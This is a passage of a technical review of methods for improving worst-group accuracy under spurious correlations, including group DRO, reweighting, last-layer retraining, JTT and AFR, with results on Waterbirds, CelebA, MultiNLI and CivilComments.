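With a strong penalty (a large λ), the model can't fit every example, and the weights determine which ones it gets wrong. At λ = 1, for instance, the boundary lies beyond the negative example, so the model misclassifies it. The usual λ for ResNet-50 is 0.0001, which is too small for the weight to have much effect here. Early stopping works in a similar way, by ending training while the slope is still small.

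Without weights, a strongly regularised model does poorly on the smallest groups. When Sagawa and colleagues raised the regularisation strength λ from 0.0001 to 1 for ERM on Waterbirds in 2019, worst-group accuracy fell from 60.0% to 21.3% on test images and from 100% to 35.7% on training images, while average test accuracy fell by less than two points. Regularisation must therefore be combined with weights or some other protection for the minority groups.

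### Weights that follow the worst group

Sagawa and colleagues combined strong regularisation with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which looks for the model whose worst group has the lowest average loss:

min over θ of [ max over groups g of (average loss in group g) ]

Training keeps one weight per group, and the weights add up to 1. Each step has three parts:

1. Draw examples from a group and compute their loss.
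2. Multiply that group's weight by e^(η · loss), where η is a small constant, and rescale all the weights to add up to 1.
3. Adjust the model's parameters to lower the loss, by an amount proportional to the group's weight.

A group with a high loss gains weight until the model improves on it. An epoch takes less than 5% longer than with ERM.

In some problems, group DRO gives the same model as a fixed set of weights. With unlimited data, it gives the same model as balancing weights in the two-feature example, because the reweighted minimiser has a log loss of 0.50 in all four groups. Any other model has a higher average loss across the groups, so its loss in the worst group must be above 0.50.

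Group DRO and fixed weighting differ when some groups are harder than others. Suppose a model is a single number b, fitted under squared loss to two groups of values. The first group has mean 0 and variance 0.5, and every value in the second is 1. The group losses are b² + 0.5 and (1 − b)². Group DRO minimises the larger loss, which gives b = 0.25, where the two are equal. A fixed weighting gives the same b if the first group has three times the total weight of the second, while equal weights give b = 0.5. The first group gets the extra weight only because its values are noisy, which no choice of b can change, so group DRO can favour a group just because its labels are unreliable.

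Sagawa and colleagues prove that such fixed weights always exist if the loss is convex and the set of models is convex, closed and bounded. Finding the weights requires solving the worst-group problem first. For non-convex models, such as neural networks, the right weights may not exist. In their counterexample, which has two data points and one parameter, one parameter value has a worst-case loss of 0.6. But every weighted average of the two losses is lowest at some other value, which fits one point well and has a loss of 1.0 on the other.

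Group DRO also needs regularisation, because a network with zero loss on every example has zero loss in its worst group too. The table gives test accuracy for networks trained with the usual settings, with a strong L2 penalty, or with early stopping.

| Regularisation | Data | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, worst group | Group DRO, average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usual | Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 97.4% |
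| Usual | CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 94.7% |
| Usual | MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 82.0% |
| Strong L2 penalty | Waterbirds | 21.3% | 84.6% | 96.6% |
| Strong L2 penalty | CelebA | 37.8% | 86.7% | 93.5% |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 6.7% | 86.0% | 93.2% |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 25.0% | 88.3% | 91.8% |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 66.0% | 77.7% | 81.4% |

With the usual settings, group DRO had almost no effect on CelebA and MultiNLI. On Waterbirds it gained 17 points, even though the networks trained with and without it both classified every training image correctly. Weights can therefore influence which perfect fit a network reaches within a realistic training time. Early stopping helped BERT on MultiNLI, but a strong penalty did not.

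Even with a strong penalty, models generalise worse on small groups than on large ones. On Waterbirds, the gap between training and test accuracy was 15.4 points in the smallest group and 1.0 in the largest. To compensate, Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant chosen on held-out data. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy by about one point.

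Fixed weights give much of the benefit on the image datasets. With a similar choice of penalties and stopping times, sampling every group equally reached 88.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 63.7% for ERM and 91.4% for group DRO. On CelebA, the figures were 83.3%, 47.8% and 88.9%, in the same order. On MultiNLI, however, equal sampling reached 64.8%, below ERM's 66.4%, while group DRO reached 77.7%.

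### A loss with a heavier tail

The weights fade because log loss shrinks exponentially as margins grow. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, propose a loss that falls more slowly once the margin m passes a threshold β:

ℓ(m) = 1 / (m − β + 1)^α for m ≥ β

For margins below β, the loss can be any decreasing function that joins smoothly at β and keeps the whole loss convex. With β = 1 and α = 1, the loss is 1/m for margins m above 1.

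Suppose again that one example has margin 10 and another has margin 20. Under log loss, the example with the smaller margin contributes about 22,000 times as much to a training step. Under the loss 1/m, it contributes four times as much, and the ratio is still four when the margins reach 1,000 and 2,000. A weight of 14.7 on the example with the larger margin more than offsets that difference, however long training lasts.

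For a linear model on separable data, Wang and colleagues prove that gradient descent converges to the direction that minimises

Σᵢ wᵢ / mᵢ^α

among all θ of length one that classify every example correctly. The starting point and the shape of the loss below β make no difference to this limit, but the weights do. In the two-point example with α = 1, the boundary settles at −0.35 instead of drifting to zero. Each point's margin ends up proportional to the cube root of its weight, so the point with weight 9 has 2.08 times the margin of the other.

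The cube root also determines how large the weights should be. Wang and colleagues study two classes of unequal size, with no spurious attribute. The inputs form one cluster per class, the number of features d is far larger than the number of examples n, and the majority class has τ times as many examples as the minority. If each minority example has a weight between τ³/2 and 2τ³, then with high probability the error on balanced test data is at most

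exp(−c · n · ‖μ‖⁴ / (τ · d))

where ‖μ‖ is the distance from the origin to each cluster's centre and c is a constant. In the same setting, the max-margin classifier has an error of at least 1/8 once τ is large enough.

A weight of τ would make the loss unbiased, but the two classes contribute equally to θ only when the weight is τ³. With so many features, the training inputs are nearly perpendicular, and each example adds its own component to θ in proportion to its margin. That margin is proportional to the cube root of the weight, so the cube root must equal τ for the contributions to be equal. At an imbalance of ten to one, the weight for each minority example is about 1,000. For other values of α, the same reasoning gives an exponent of α + 2.

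Wang and colleagues tested the loss on 2% of CelebA, which included only 33 blond men, and trained ResNet-50 networks until they fitted every image. The next table gives accuracy with all four groups counted equally, averaged over ten runs.

| Weights | Log loss | Polynomial tail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 79.6% | 78.5% |
| Inverse of group size | 79.3% | 80.7% |
| Inverse of group size, squared | 78.7% | 82.7% |
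| Inverse of group size, early stopping | 84.9% | 84.0% |
| Inverse of group size, squared, early stopping | 85.1% | 85.9% |

In networks that fitted every image, weights helped only with the polynomial loss, and larger weights helped more. But ordinary log loss with early stopping did better than either loss without early stopping.

Worst-group accuracy was highest with a simpler method, discarding images until the groups were equal in size. Accuracy averaged 72.1%, with a standard error of 8.6 points, even though only 132 images remained. Group DRO scored 60.4% with log loss and 66.5% with the polynomial loss. After tuning, the polynomial loss reached 53.3%, compared with 43.1% for weighted log loss.

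### Scaling the outputs by group

Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, keep the exponential tail but change what goes into it. Their vector-scaling loss has three constants for each class or group:

ℓ(m) = ω · ln(1 + e^(ι − Δ·m))

Here ω is an ordinary weight, ι is an additive term and Δ is a multiplicative one. When the margin m is large, the loss is close to e^(−(Δ·m − ι − ln ω)). ω and ι each shift the exponent by a fixed amount, which matters less as m grows. Δ multiplies the margin, so its effect on the exponent grows in proportion to m.

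Kini and colleagues prove that ω and ι don't affect the limit for linear models on separable data. The limit is the shortest θ that gives every example a margin of at least 1/Δ, up to a common factor. In the two-point example, if Δ is 1/3 for the positive point and 1 for the negative one, the positive point gets three times the margin and the boundary stays at −0.5.

Requiring larger margins for minority examples also reduces a classifier's reliance on a spurious feature. The linear model of memorisation in the previous section had 2,700 majority examples, 300 minority examples and many noise features. When only the spurious feature and noise are available, the max-margin classifier gives the spurious feature a coefficient of 0.8. Requiring a margin of δ for the minority examples changes this to 0.9 − 0.1δ, because memorising those examples then takes larger weights on the noise features.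 The coefficient is 0.6 at δ = 3 and zero at δ = 9.

A small Δ has the opposite effect early in training. When the outputs are near zero, Δ acts like an ordinary weight, so a minority group with Δ = 1/3 contributes only a third as much as it otherwise would. Kini and colleagues use the additive term to make up for this. In a test on CIFAR-10 with very unequal class sizes, networks without the term reached about 93% training accuracy after 200 epochs, compared with 97% for networks with it. After 300 epochs their test accuracies were nearly the same, as the theory predicts.

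For Waterbirds, Δ is the ratio of the group's size to the largest group's size, raised to the power 0.3. In a linear model, this would give waterbirds on land about 3.5 times the margin of landbirds on land. The table gives worst-group accuracy after 300 epochs without early stopping.

| Terms in the loss | Without group DRO | With group DRO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (log loss) | 68.1% | 75.2% |
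| Additive | 70.1% | 74.3% |
| Multiplicative | 75.4% | 79.9% |
| Both | 76.7% | 78.9% |

The multiplicative terms account for nearly all of the gain. Standard deviations over ten runs were between 1.0 and 2.6 points, so the differences between the last two rows could be due to chance. Kini and colleagues did not tune the exponent, and they expect tuning to improve the results. The best result is still well below the 88% to 91% that Sagawa and colleagues reached with a strong penalty and early stopping.

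### Retraining only the last layer

The methods above all change how the whole network is trained. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that this is often unnecessary, because a network trained in the ordinary way already learns the core features but gives them too little weight in its final layer.

Their main evidence comes from ResNet-50 networks trained with ERM on versions of Waterbirds. They tested each network on ordinary images and on birds against a plain grey background.

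| Training images | Worst group, ordinary images | Worst group, grey background |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% on matching background | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% on matching background | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% on matching background | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey background only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network trained without any images of waterbirds on land still recognised birds almost as well as one trained on images without backgrounds. Its accuracy on ordinary images was low because the background outweighed the bird in its output. They also found that the network's output for an image was close to the sum of its outputs for the bird alone and for the background alone, so a linear last layer could plausibly remove the background's contribution and keep the bird's.

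Deep feature reweighting trains a network with ERM and then discards its last layer. It drops held-out images until the groups are equal in size, then fits a new last layer to the rest by logistic regression. It repeats this for ten random balanced subsets and averages the coefficients. Despite its name, the method balances the groups by subsampling, not by weighting.

An L1 penalty, which pushes coefficients to exactly zero, limits overfitting. Overfitting is a risk because ResNet-50 supplies 2,048 features, while a balanced subset of the Waterbirds held-out set has only 532 images, since the two smallest of its four groups have 133 each. Retraining on the original training images works less well than retraining on held-out images, probably because the network has already memorised the minority examples in the training set, so its features look more reliable for those images than they would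 for new ones.

| Data | ERM, worst group | Last layer retrained, worst group | ERM, average | Last layer retrained, average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

CivilComments is a collection of online comments labelled toxic or not, in which comments that mention demographic groups such as women or Muslims are more often labelled toxic. The retrained networks performed about as well as networks trained with group DRO in published results. Group DRO requires group labels for every training example, while retraining requires them only for the held-out data and takes minutes once the network has computed its features.

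The last layer can use only features that the network has learned. The networks for Waterbirds and CelebA were pretrained on ImageNet, so they had already learned a great deal about recognising objects, including birds. Schrouff and colleagues suspect that last-layer retraining depends on such pretraining. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with small networks trained from scratch on images with two halves. The top half, a handwritten 0 or 1, was the spurious feature, and the bottom half showed a harder digit, an item of clothing or a vehicle.

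When the two halves of the image matched in 95% or 99% of the training images, retraining the last layer recovered the core feature almost perfectly. When they matched in every image, retraining still worked well for digits and clothing but not for vehicles. Pretraining is therefore not essential, but without it a network may never learn a difficult core feature if the training data contain no images with mismatched halves.

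In another test, retraining the last layer of an ImageNet network on images without reliable texture raised the share of decisions based on shape instead of texture from 21% to 34%. Training a whole network on these images raised it to 81%.

### Comparing the methods

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared several of these methods in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method on each dataset, ran each combination five times, and chose the best by worst-group accuracy on held-out data. The last two columns give averages over the four datasets, first for the best settings overall and then for the best settings with a weak penalty and no early stopping.

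| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average | Weak regularisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% | 64.1% |
| Weighted sampling | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% | 66.4% |
| Subsampling | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% | 77.3% |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% | 70.2% |

The three methods that use groups differed significantly only on MultiNLI. The last column closely fits the theory in the previous section. Without strong regularisation, weighted sampling and group DRO lost 10 to 12 points, while subsampling lost 1.5. On Waterbirds, the best settings for weighted sampling combined a very strong penalty with stopping after three of a possible 360 epochs, while the best settings for subsampling ran for 175 epochs. An epoch took 5 minutes with subsampling, 33 with weighted sampling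 and 39 with group DRO.

ERM's 85.5% on Waterbirds is far above the 60% to 75% in the other studies. Idrissi and colleagues chose ERM's settings using groups in the held-out data. This way of choosing settings accounts for much of the improvement that other papers credit to their methods. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy instead, every method lost at least 10 points. Comparing a carefully tuned weighting method with an untuned ERM baseline therefore overstates the value of the weights.

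In MultiNLI, unlike the other datasets, only 7% of sentence pairs contain one of the negation words that define the attribute. Equalizing the six groups would raise the share of the smallest, entailed pairs with negation, to about 23 times its natural level, and doing so by subsampling would discard 96% of the data. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that full balancing does more harm here than removing such a mild correlation does good, while group DRO can raise a group's weight only as far as its loss requires.

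They also suggest that weighted sampling with early stopping resembles subsampling, because a short run includes every minority example but only some of the majority. On CelebA, one epoch of equal sampling draws each blond man 29 times on average and includes 43% of the non-blond women. But it would include 97% of those women after six epochs, about when their best CelebA models stopped training, so the resemblance is too brief to explain those results.

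Idrissi and colleagues did not test weighting the loss. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) did in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, although they balanced classes instead of groups. They fine-tuned pretrained networks without early stopping until the networks fitted the data closely. On CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy first rose and then collapsed, whether they weighted the loss or the sampling, and ended no better than without balancing. They attribute this to overfitting the minority group within the smaller class, whose few examples are sampled too often or weighted too heavily.

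Discarding examples from the larger class avoided the collapse on CelebA but did harm on Waterbirds. Cutting the landbirds to the number of waterbirds leaves only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water, which counter the correlation. Subsampling by group would also leave 56 of them, but it would cut the landbirds on land to 56 as well, so the background would no longer predict the label. However, this requires a record of each image's background.

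LaBonte and colleagues propose discarding part of the larger class and balancing the remaining data by weighted sampling. On Waterbirds, this mixture reached 81.1% when discarding left twice as many landbirds as waterbirds, compared with 79.9% for weighted sampling alone. On CelebA, discarding examples until the classes were equal in size still worked best, at 74.1%.

Whether larger models do worse on minority groups, as earlier work found, can depend on how the classes are balanced. With a suitable form of class balancing, worst-group accuracy generally rose with the size of a pretrained network, by up to 12 points among networks that fitted every training example. With no balancing or an unsuitable form, accuracy stayed level or fell as size increased.

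### When discarding data helps

*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022), the analysis by Chaudhuri and colleagues mentioned earlier, finds that how discarding examples affects a model's reliability depends on the tails of the data. More classifiers fit a smaller dataset, and the worst of them can be no better than before, but training may not select that one. The paper therefore examines the classifier that training does select.

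In the earlier example of two normal distributions centred at −4 and +4, the larger class had more extreme examples, which pushed the max-margin boundary to 0.37. If each class is instead uniform with the same standard deviation of 1, no value can lie more than 1.73 from its centre. The most extreme of 1,000 examples is on average 1.729 away and the most extreme of 100 is 1.698 away, so the boundary is at 0.015. Discarding 900 majority examples would therefore barely move it.

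Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that subsampling beats ERM on imbalanced classes whose distributions have tails, such as normal distributions, and makes no difference when they don't, as with uniform distributions. They extend the analysis to groups and to data with many noise features, and support it with experiments on Waterbirds and CelebA. Real photographs include many atypical examples, which may be why subsampling does so well on these benchmarks despite using so little data. Idrissi and colleagues offer another explanation, that the tasks may be too easy.

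### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly treats these methods as baselines or components. In *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) add a penalty to the worst-group loss. They compute the average internal representation of each group. The spurious direction is the difference between the averages of groups with the same label but different attributes, and the core direction is the difference between those with the same attribute but different labels. The penalty rises as the last layer relies more on the spurious direction and falls as it relies more on the core one. The table gives worst-group accuracy, including on MetaShift, another collection of photographs.

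| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | Colored MNIST |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 69.1% | 62.6% | 82.6% | 30.9% |
| Resampling | 77.7% | 87.4% | 85.6% | 72.2% |
| Group DRO | 78.6% | 89.0% | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| Group loss with penalty | 91.2% | 91.4% | 86.7% | 73.6% |

Resampling comes within two points of group DRO on all four datasets. But Park and colleagues took the first three rows from a 2023 benchmark, except for the Colored MNIST results. The figure for group DRO on Waterbirds is 78.6% in their table, 87.1% in Idrissi and colleagues' comparison and 91.4% in the original paper. That spread is as large as the new method's lead over group DRO on Waterbirds, so differences in tuning may explain much of the lead.

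Last-layer retraining is also used to choose between networks. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) saves a network at several points in training and retrains the last layer of each version on balanced held-out data before comparing their worst-group accuracy, because a version that does badly with its original last layer may have the best features. This procedure, combined with a method for training without group labels, raised average worst-group accuracy to 87.0%, from 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same access to group labels.

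The text models in the benchmark studies above are versions of BERT, which is very small by 2026 standards. So the results are not direct evidence about group weights in large language models, or in the reward models used to score their answers during training.

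## Weighting when the spurious feature is not recorded

Balancing weights, group DRO and last-layer retraining all require someone to record the spurious feature, either for every training example or for a held-out set. When nobody has recorded it for the training data, a common substitute is guessing which examples go against the correlation and giving those more weight. Lin and colleagues proved that one cannot tell from the pooled examples alone which feature is spurious, so every guess of this kind depends on an assumption about how the spurious feature differs from the core one.

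### Just Train Twice

The most common assumption is that a network learns the spurious feature first. The method in *Just Train Twice*, known as JTT, uses this in four steps:

1. Train a network with ERM for T epochs, stopping before it can memorise the exceptions.
2. Collect the training examples it misclassifies, which form the error set.
3. Build a new training set with λ copies of each example in the error set and one copy of every other example.
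4. Train a new network on this set with ERM.

In the two-feature example, the first model predicts the label from the spurious feature s, so it misclassifies exactly the 100 minority examples in every 1,000. Setting λ = 9 gives these examples the same total weight as the 900 majority examples, as balancing weights do.

The guess is less accurate on Waterbirds. The error set included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but most of its images came from other groups. The shares below are calculated from the researchers' figures for how over-represented each group was.

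| Group | Share of training images | Share of error set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Landbird on land | 72.9% | 1% |
| Landbird on water | 3.8% | 27% |
| Waterbird on land | 1.2% | 19% |
| Waterbird on water | 22.0% | 53% |

More than half of the error set consists of waterbirds on water, a majority group. The researchers suspect that the first network misclassifies them because waterbirds are the rarer label. Without these images, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. Swapping every image in the error set for a random one from the same group lowered accuracy by less than a point, so the mix of groups matters more than the particular images.

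The stopping time T also matters. If T is too small, the network gets nearly everything wrong, and if T is too large, the network has memorised the exceptions and the error set is nearly empty. On Waterbirds, values between 40 and 60 epochs worked well. Keeping the error set fixed also helps. Recomputing it every 10 epochs while training the second network gave a worst-group accuracy of only 77.1%.

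JTT fails if the first model's mistakes come from the core feature. Suppose the core feature c is right 90% of the time and the spurious feature s only 80%. The first model then predicts from c, and its mistakes are the examples in which c is wrong. Setting λ = 9 makes c right only half the time in the new training set but leaves s right 80% of the time, so the second model relies on s, even though the first model's predictions did not depend on it.

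### Automatic Feature Reweighting

A network that fits every training example still does badly on new examples from the minority groups. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, use this to avoid choosing a stopping time. Their method, AFR, trains a network with ERM on 80% of the training data until it converges. It then computes p̂, the probability the network gives to the correct label, for each example in the other 20%, and weights that example by

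μ ∝ β_y · e^(−γ·p̂)

Here β_y is one divided by the number of examples with that label, and γ sets how strongly the weights favour badly predicted examples. AFR uses these weights to retrain only the last layer, with a penalty for moving far from the original layer. At γ = 4.4, an example with p̂ = 0.05 has 52 times the weight of one with the same label and p̂ = 0.95. On Waterbirds this gave the four groups 15%, 23%, 31% and 31% of the total weight, close to the 25% that each would get under uniform group weights.

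The table compares worst-group accuracy for AFR, JTT and Learning from Failure, an earlier method described below. The settings for all three were chosen using recorded groups in a validation set.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% | 58.8% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
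| AFR | 90.4% | 82.0% | 73.4% | 68.7% |

On average, JTT closed 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO. But on CivilComments, balancing the labels does about as well as group DRO. Compared with ERM, AFR took 6% longer to train and JTT took about three times as long.

AFR's weights could not balance the groups in CelebA. The first model does badly on blond women as well as blond men, and there are more than 16 times as many blond women, so they receive most of the extra weight. Qiu and colleagues trained a separate neural network to find the most balanced weights possible from the first model's predictions and the labels, but it could not balance the groups either. Retraining the last layer on the same data with group-balanced weights reached 86%, four points higher than with AFR's weights. A better formula would therefore not close the gap, because the predictions do not contain the necessary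 information.

### Disagreement with a deliberately biased model

Instead of waiting for an ordinary network to make mistakes, one can train a model to be as biased as possible. Learning from Failure, which *Just Train Twice* describes, trains its biased model with the loss (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability of the correct label and q is between 0 and 1. Compared with log loss, this multiplies each example's effect on training by p^q. At q = 0.7, an example with p = 0.9 keeps 93% of its effect and one with p = 0.1 keeps only 20%, so the model concentrates on the examples it already finds easy. A second model trains alongside it, with each example weighted by

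loss of biased model / (loss of biased model + loss of second model)

If the biased model gives a waterbird on land a 5% chance of being a waterbird and the second model gives it 60%, the weight is 0.85. For a waterbird on water with probabilities of 98% and 80%, the weight is 0.08.

A simpler choice is to weight each example by 1 − p, the probability that the biased model gives to the wrong label. For two labels, this removes the correlation exactly if the biased model has learned only P(y | a). The weighted frequency of a group is then P(a) · P(y | a) · P(other label | a), which is the same for both labels. But if the biased model also uses the core feature, the weights remove that feature's correlation with the label too. The next table shows both versions applied to the two-feature example.

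| Core feature | Spurious feature | Examples | Weighted count, biased model uses s only | Weighted count, biased model uses s and c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| right | right | 720 | 72 | 19 |
| wrong | right | 180 | 18 | 55 |
| right | wrong | 80 | 72 | 55 |
| wrong | wrong | 20 | 18 | 19 |

In both versions, s matches the label half the time. The core feature matches it 80% of the time in the first version but only 50% in the second, which leaves nothing to learn. A biased model that is too accurate is therefore worse than a less accurate one. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for models trained on images and text. It uses the text encoder's representation of each class name to remove class information from the image features, trains the biased classifier on what remains, and infers the groups from that classifier.

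### Signals other than mistakes

Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, looks for minority examples after the network has fitted all the training data. The idea is that the network classifies majority examples by a shared rule but memorises minority examples individually, so small changes to the input should change its predictions on them more easily. Kumar blurred each Waterbirds training image and flagged those whose predicted label changed. This flagged 70.7% of the landbirds on water and 69.6% of the waterbirds on land, but only 7.3% of the landbirds on land and 3.5% of the waterbirds on water.

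Of the 462 flagged images, only 169 belonged to a minority group. Kumar split each class into flagged and unflagged images and sampled the four resulting sets equally. Based on the reported rates, this lowers the odds ratio between label and background from 359 to about 13, so even imprecise flagging removes much of the correlation. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the same procedure used the true groups.

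These figures come from one dataset and one random seed, and the signal may have a cause other than memorisation. Blurring removes the fine detail of the bird but leaves the background colours, so a waterbird on land may start to look like a landbird whether or not the network had memorised the image. If this explains the signal, the method would work less well when the spurious feature is a fine detail.

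Li and colleagues instead identify minority examples by their distance to the class averages. They model an example as a core feature equal to the label, a spurious feature of size B that agrees with the label with probability ρ, and noise. An example from a minority group is closer to the average of the wrong class than to that of its own when (2ρ − 1) · B² is greater than 1. At ρ = 0.9, the spurious feature needs to be only 12% larger than the core one. Below that threshold, every example is closest to its own class's average, so the method finds no minority examples.

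In *Class-Conditional Distribution Balancing for Group Robust Classification*, Zhao, Zhang and Li (2025) avoid dividing the data into groups. If label and attribute are independent, the attribute has the same distribution within each class as in the whole dataset, and they try to restore that match without knowing the attribute. But core features also differ between classes, and matching their distributions too would remove their association with the label, as in the last column of the table above. In *Fine-Grained Class-Conditional Distribution Balancing for Debiased Learning*, Zhao and Zhang point out that the first version models each distribution as a single normal distribution, which rarely fits real data. Their revision computes weights for each combination of true and predicted label. They report that it performs as well as methods that use recorded attributes on tasks with two labels,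 and better on strongly biased tasks with many labels or several spurious features.

### Two criteria for inferred groups

Some methods use the guess to divide the training data into sets, then train a model whose features have the same relationship with the label in every set. Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, ask which divisions make this work. They call the sets groups, but each one may contain both labels, so "strata" is a clearer name. They assume that the core and spurious features are independent given the label, and give two necessary conditions:

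- **Falsity exposure.** If some function of the spurious features has the same relationship with the label in every stratum, it must be unrelated to the label overall. Otherwise it looks as stable as a core feature, and the model has no reason to drop it.
- **Label balance.** The labels must occur in the same proportions in every stratum. If 80% of one stratum and 20% of another are waterbirds, the same bird has a different chance of being a waterbird in each. A model that uses only the bird would then violate the requirement that the relationship stay the same.

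To meet the first criterion, Chen and colleagues start from a reference model that should use only spurious features. They test whether its predictions differ between the two labels. If they do, the researchers split the data at the median prediction and test each half in the same way, until the predictions no longer differ clearly between labels within any stratum. To meet the second, they weight each example by

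w = P(y) / P(y | stratum)

This is the balancing weight with the stratum in place of the attribute.

Their Theorem 5.1 covers the ideal case, in which the reference model is the best predictor of the label from the spurious features alone and its predictions are independent of the label within each stratum. The model that minimises the weighted loss plus the invariance penalty then makes predictions that are independent of the spurious features given the label, a property called separation.

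This result is due largely to the weights. When the strata depend only on the reference model's predictions, the spurious features are independent of the label within each stratum. Weighting makes the stratum independent of the label too. The spurious features are therefore independent of the label in the weighted data, and by the earlier argument the reweighted minimiser does not depend on them, even without a penalty.

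### Several spurious features

EIIL, an earlier method, divides the data into two strata, roughly the examples that fit the spurious correlation and those that do not. This is enough for one binary spurious feature with evenly split labels, but Chen and colleagues prove that it can fail when there are two such features.

Suppose that s agrees with the label 90% of the time and t agrees 80% of the time, independently given the label. The split follows s, the stronger feature, so s always agrees with the label in the majority stratum and never does in the minority one. But t agrees with the label 80% of the time in both strata, so it looks like a stable feature and the final model relies on it. JTT has the same weakness if its first model follows s, because repeating the examples in which s disagrees with the label does not change how often t agrees.

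A reference model that uses both features avoids this. It gives label +1 a probability of 97% when both features are +1, 69% when only s is +1, 31% when only t is +1, and 3% when neither is. These four predictions define four strata. Weighting the examples so that the two labels are equally common in each stratum makes each feature match the label exactly half the time.

Chen and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with two spurious features, a colour and a patch. Because some labels are flipped, a model that ignores both features can reach at most 75% accuracy. The table shows accuracy on shifted test data for versions with the same penalty. The first column of results uses settings chosen on shifted data, which would not normally be available, and the second uses settings chosen with the inferred strata.

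| Strata | Label-balancing weights | Settings chosen on shifted data | Settings chosen with strata |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (ERM) | no | 54.5% | – |
| EIIL's two strata | no | 63.6% | 51.0% |
| True majority and minority | no | 63.9% | 50.7% |
| From a trained reference model | no | 53.5% | 50.9% |
| From a trained reference model | yes | 67.5% | 67.5% |
| From the true spurious features | yes | 70.2% | 70.9% |
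| From the true spurious features | deliberately wrong | 59.4% | 56.2% |

Knowing the true majority and minority hardly helped, so the problem with two strata is the division itself, not errors in guessing it. Finer strata without the weights did no better than ERM. On a text task where word overlap between two sentences misleads the model, weighted strata reached 69% to 71% accuracy, depending on the penalty, compared with 65% for ERM.

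### Wrong and noisy groups

Recorded groups can also be wrong. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, give an example in which no weighting of the available groups can succeed. The training data come in two sets, each mixing both values of an attribute:

| Set | Share with label 1 when a = 0 | Share with label 1 when a = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
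| First | 50% | 100% |
| Second | 0% | 50% |

Giving the second set more weight increases the influence of examples with a = 1 and label 0, which weaken the correlation, but also of examples with a = 0 and label 0, which strengthen it. If both attribute values are equally common in each set, the share with label 1 is 50 percentage points higher for a = 1 than for a = 0, whatever weights the two sets have. Zhou, Ma and colleagues therefore also weight individual examples within each set.

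Random errors in the attribute do damage at surprisingly low rates. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, study a linear model with unlimited data in which the recorded attribute is wrong with probability p. They prove that weighting and subsampling lose worst-group accuracy equally as p rises, and that at p = 50% both are no better than ERM. Their formula for the true share of each group after balancing gives these figures for the two-feature example:

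| Attribute records that are wrong | True minority share of the weight | Coefficient of s in the log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 50% | 0 |
| 5% | 34% | 0.65 |
| 10% | 26% | 1.07 |
| 20% | 17% | 1.60 |
| 50% | 10% | 2.20 |

Errors in the recorded groups do a lot of damage because majority examples are so common. With 5% errors, about a third of the examples recorded as minority belong to the majority, and they receive weight meant for the minority. Somewhere between 10% and 20% errors, the coefficient on s passes the core feature's coefficient of 1.39, and the model's answers start to follow s again.

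Stromberg and colleagues ignore the recorded attributes. Their method trains a linear classifier on the network's last-layer features, with a penalty strong enough that the classifier should learn only the spurious feature. It then treats the examples this classifier gets wrong as the minority and gives them more weight when retraining the last layer. On several datasets, it beat methods that rely on recorded attributes when only 5% of the records were wrong.

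### Mislabelled examples

Using a model's mistakes to guess which examples are in the minority has a different weakness: a mislabelled majority example looks just like a minority one. If 10% of the labels in Waterbirds are flipped at random, about 350 landbirds on land become "waterbirds on land", while only about 50 of the 56 real waterbirds on land keep their label, so about seven in eight images in that apparent group are mislabelled. Recording the background does not help, because the error is in the label.

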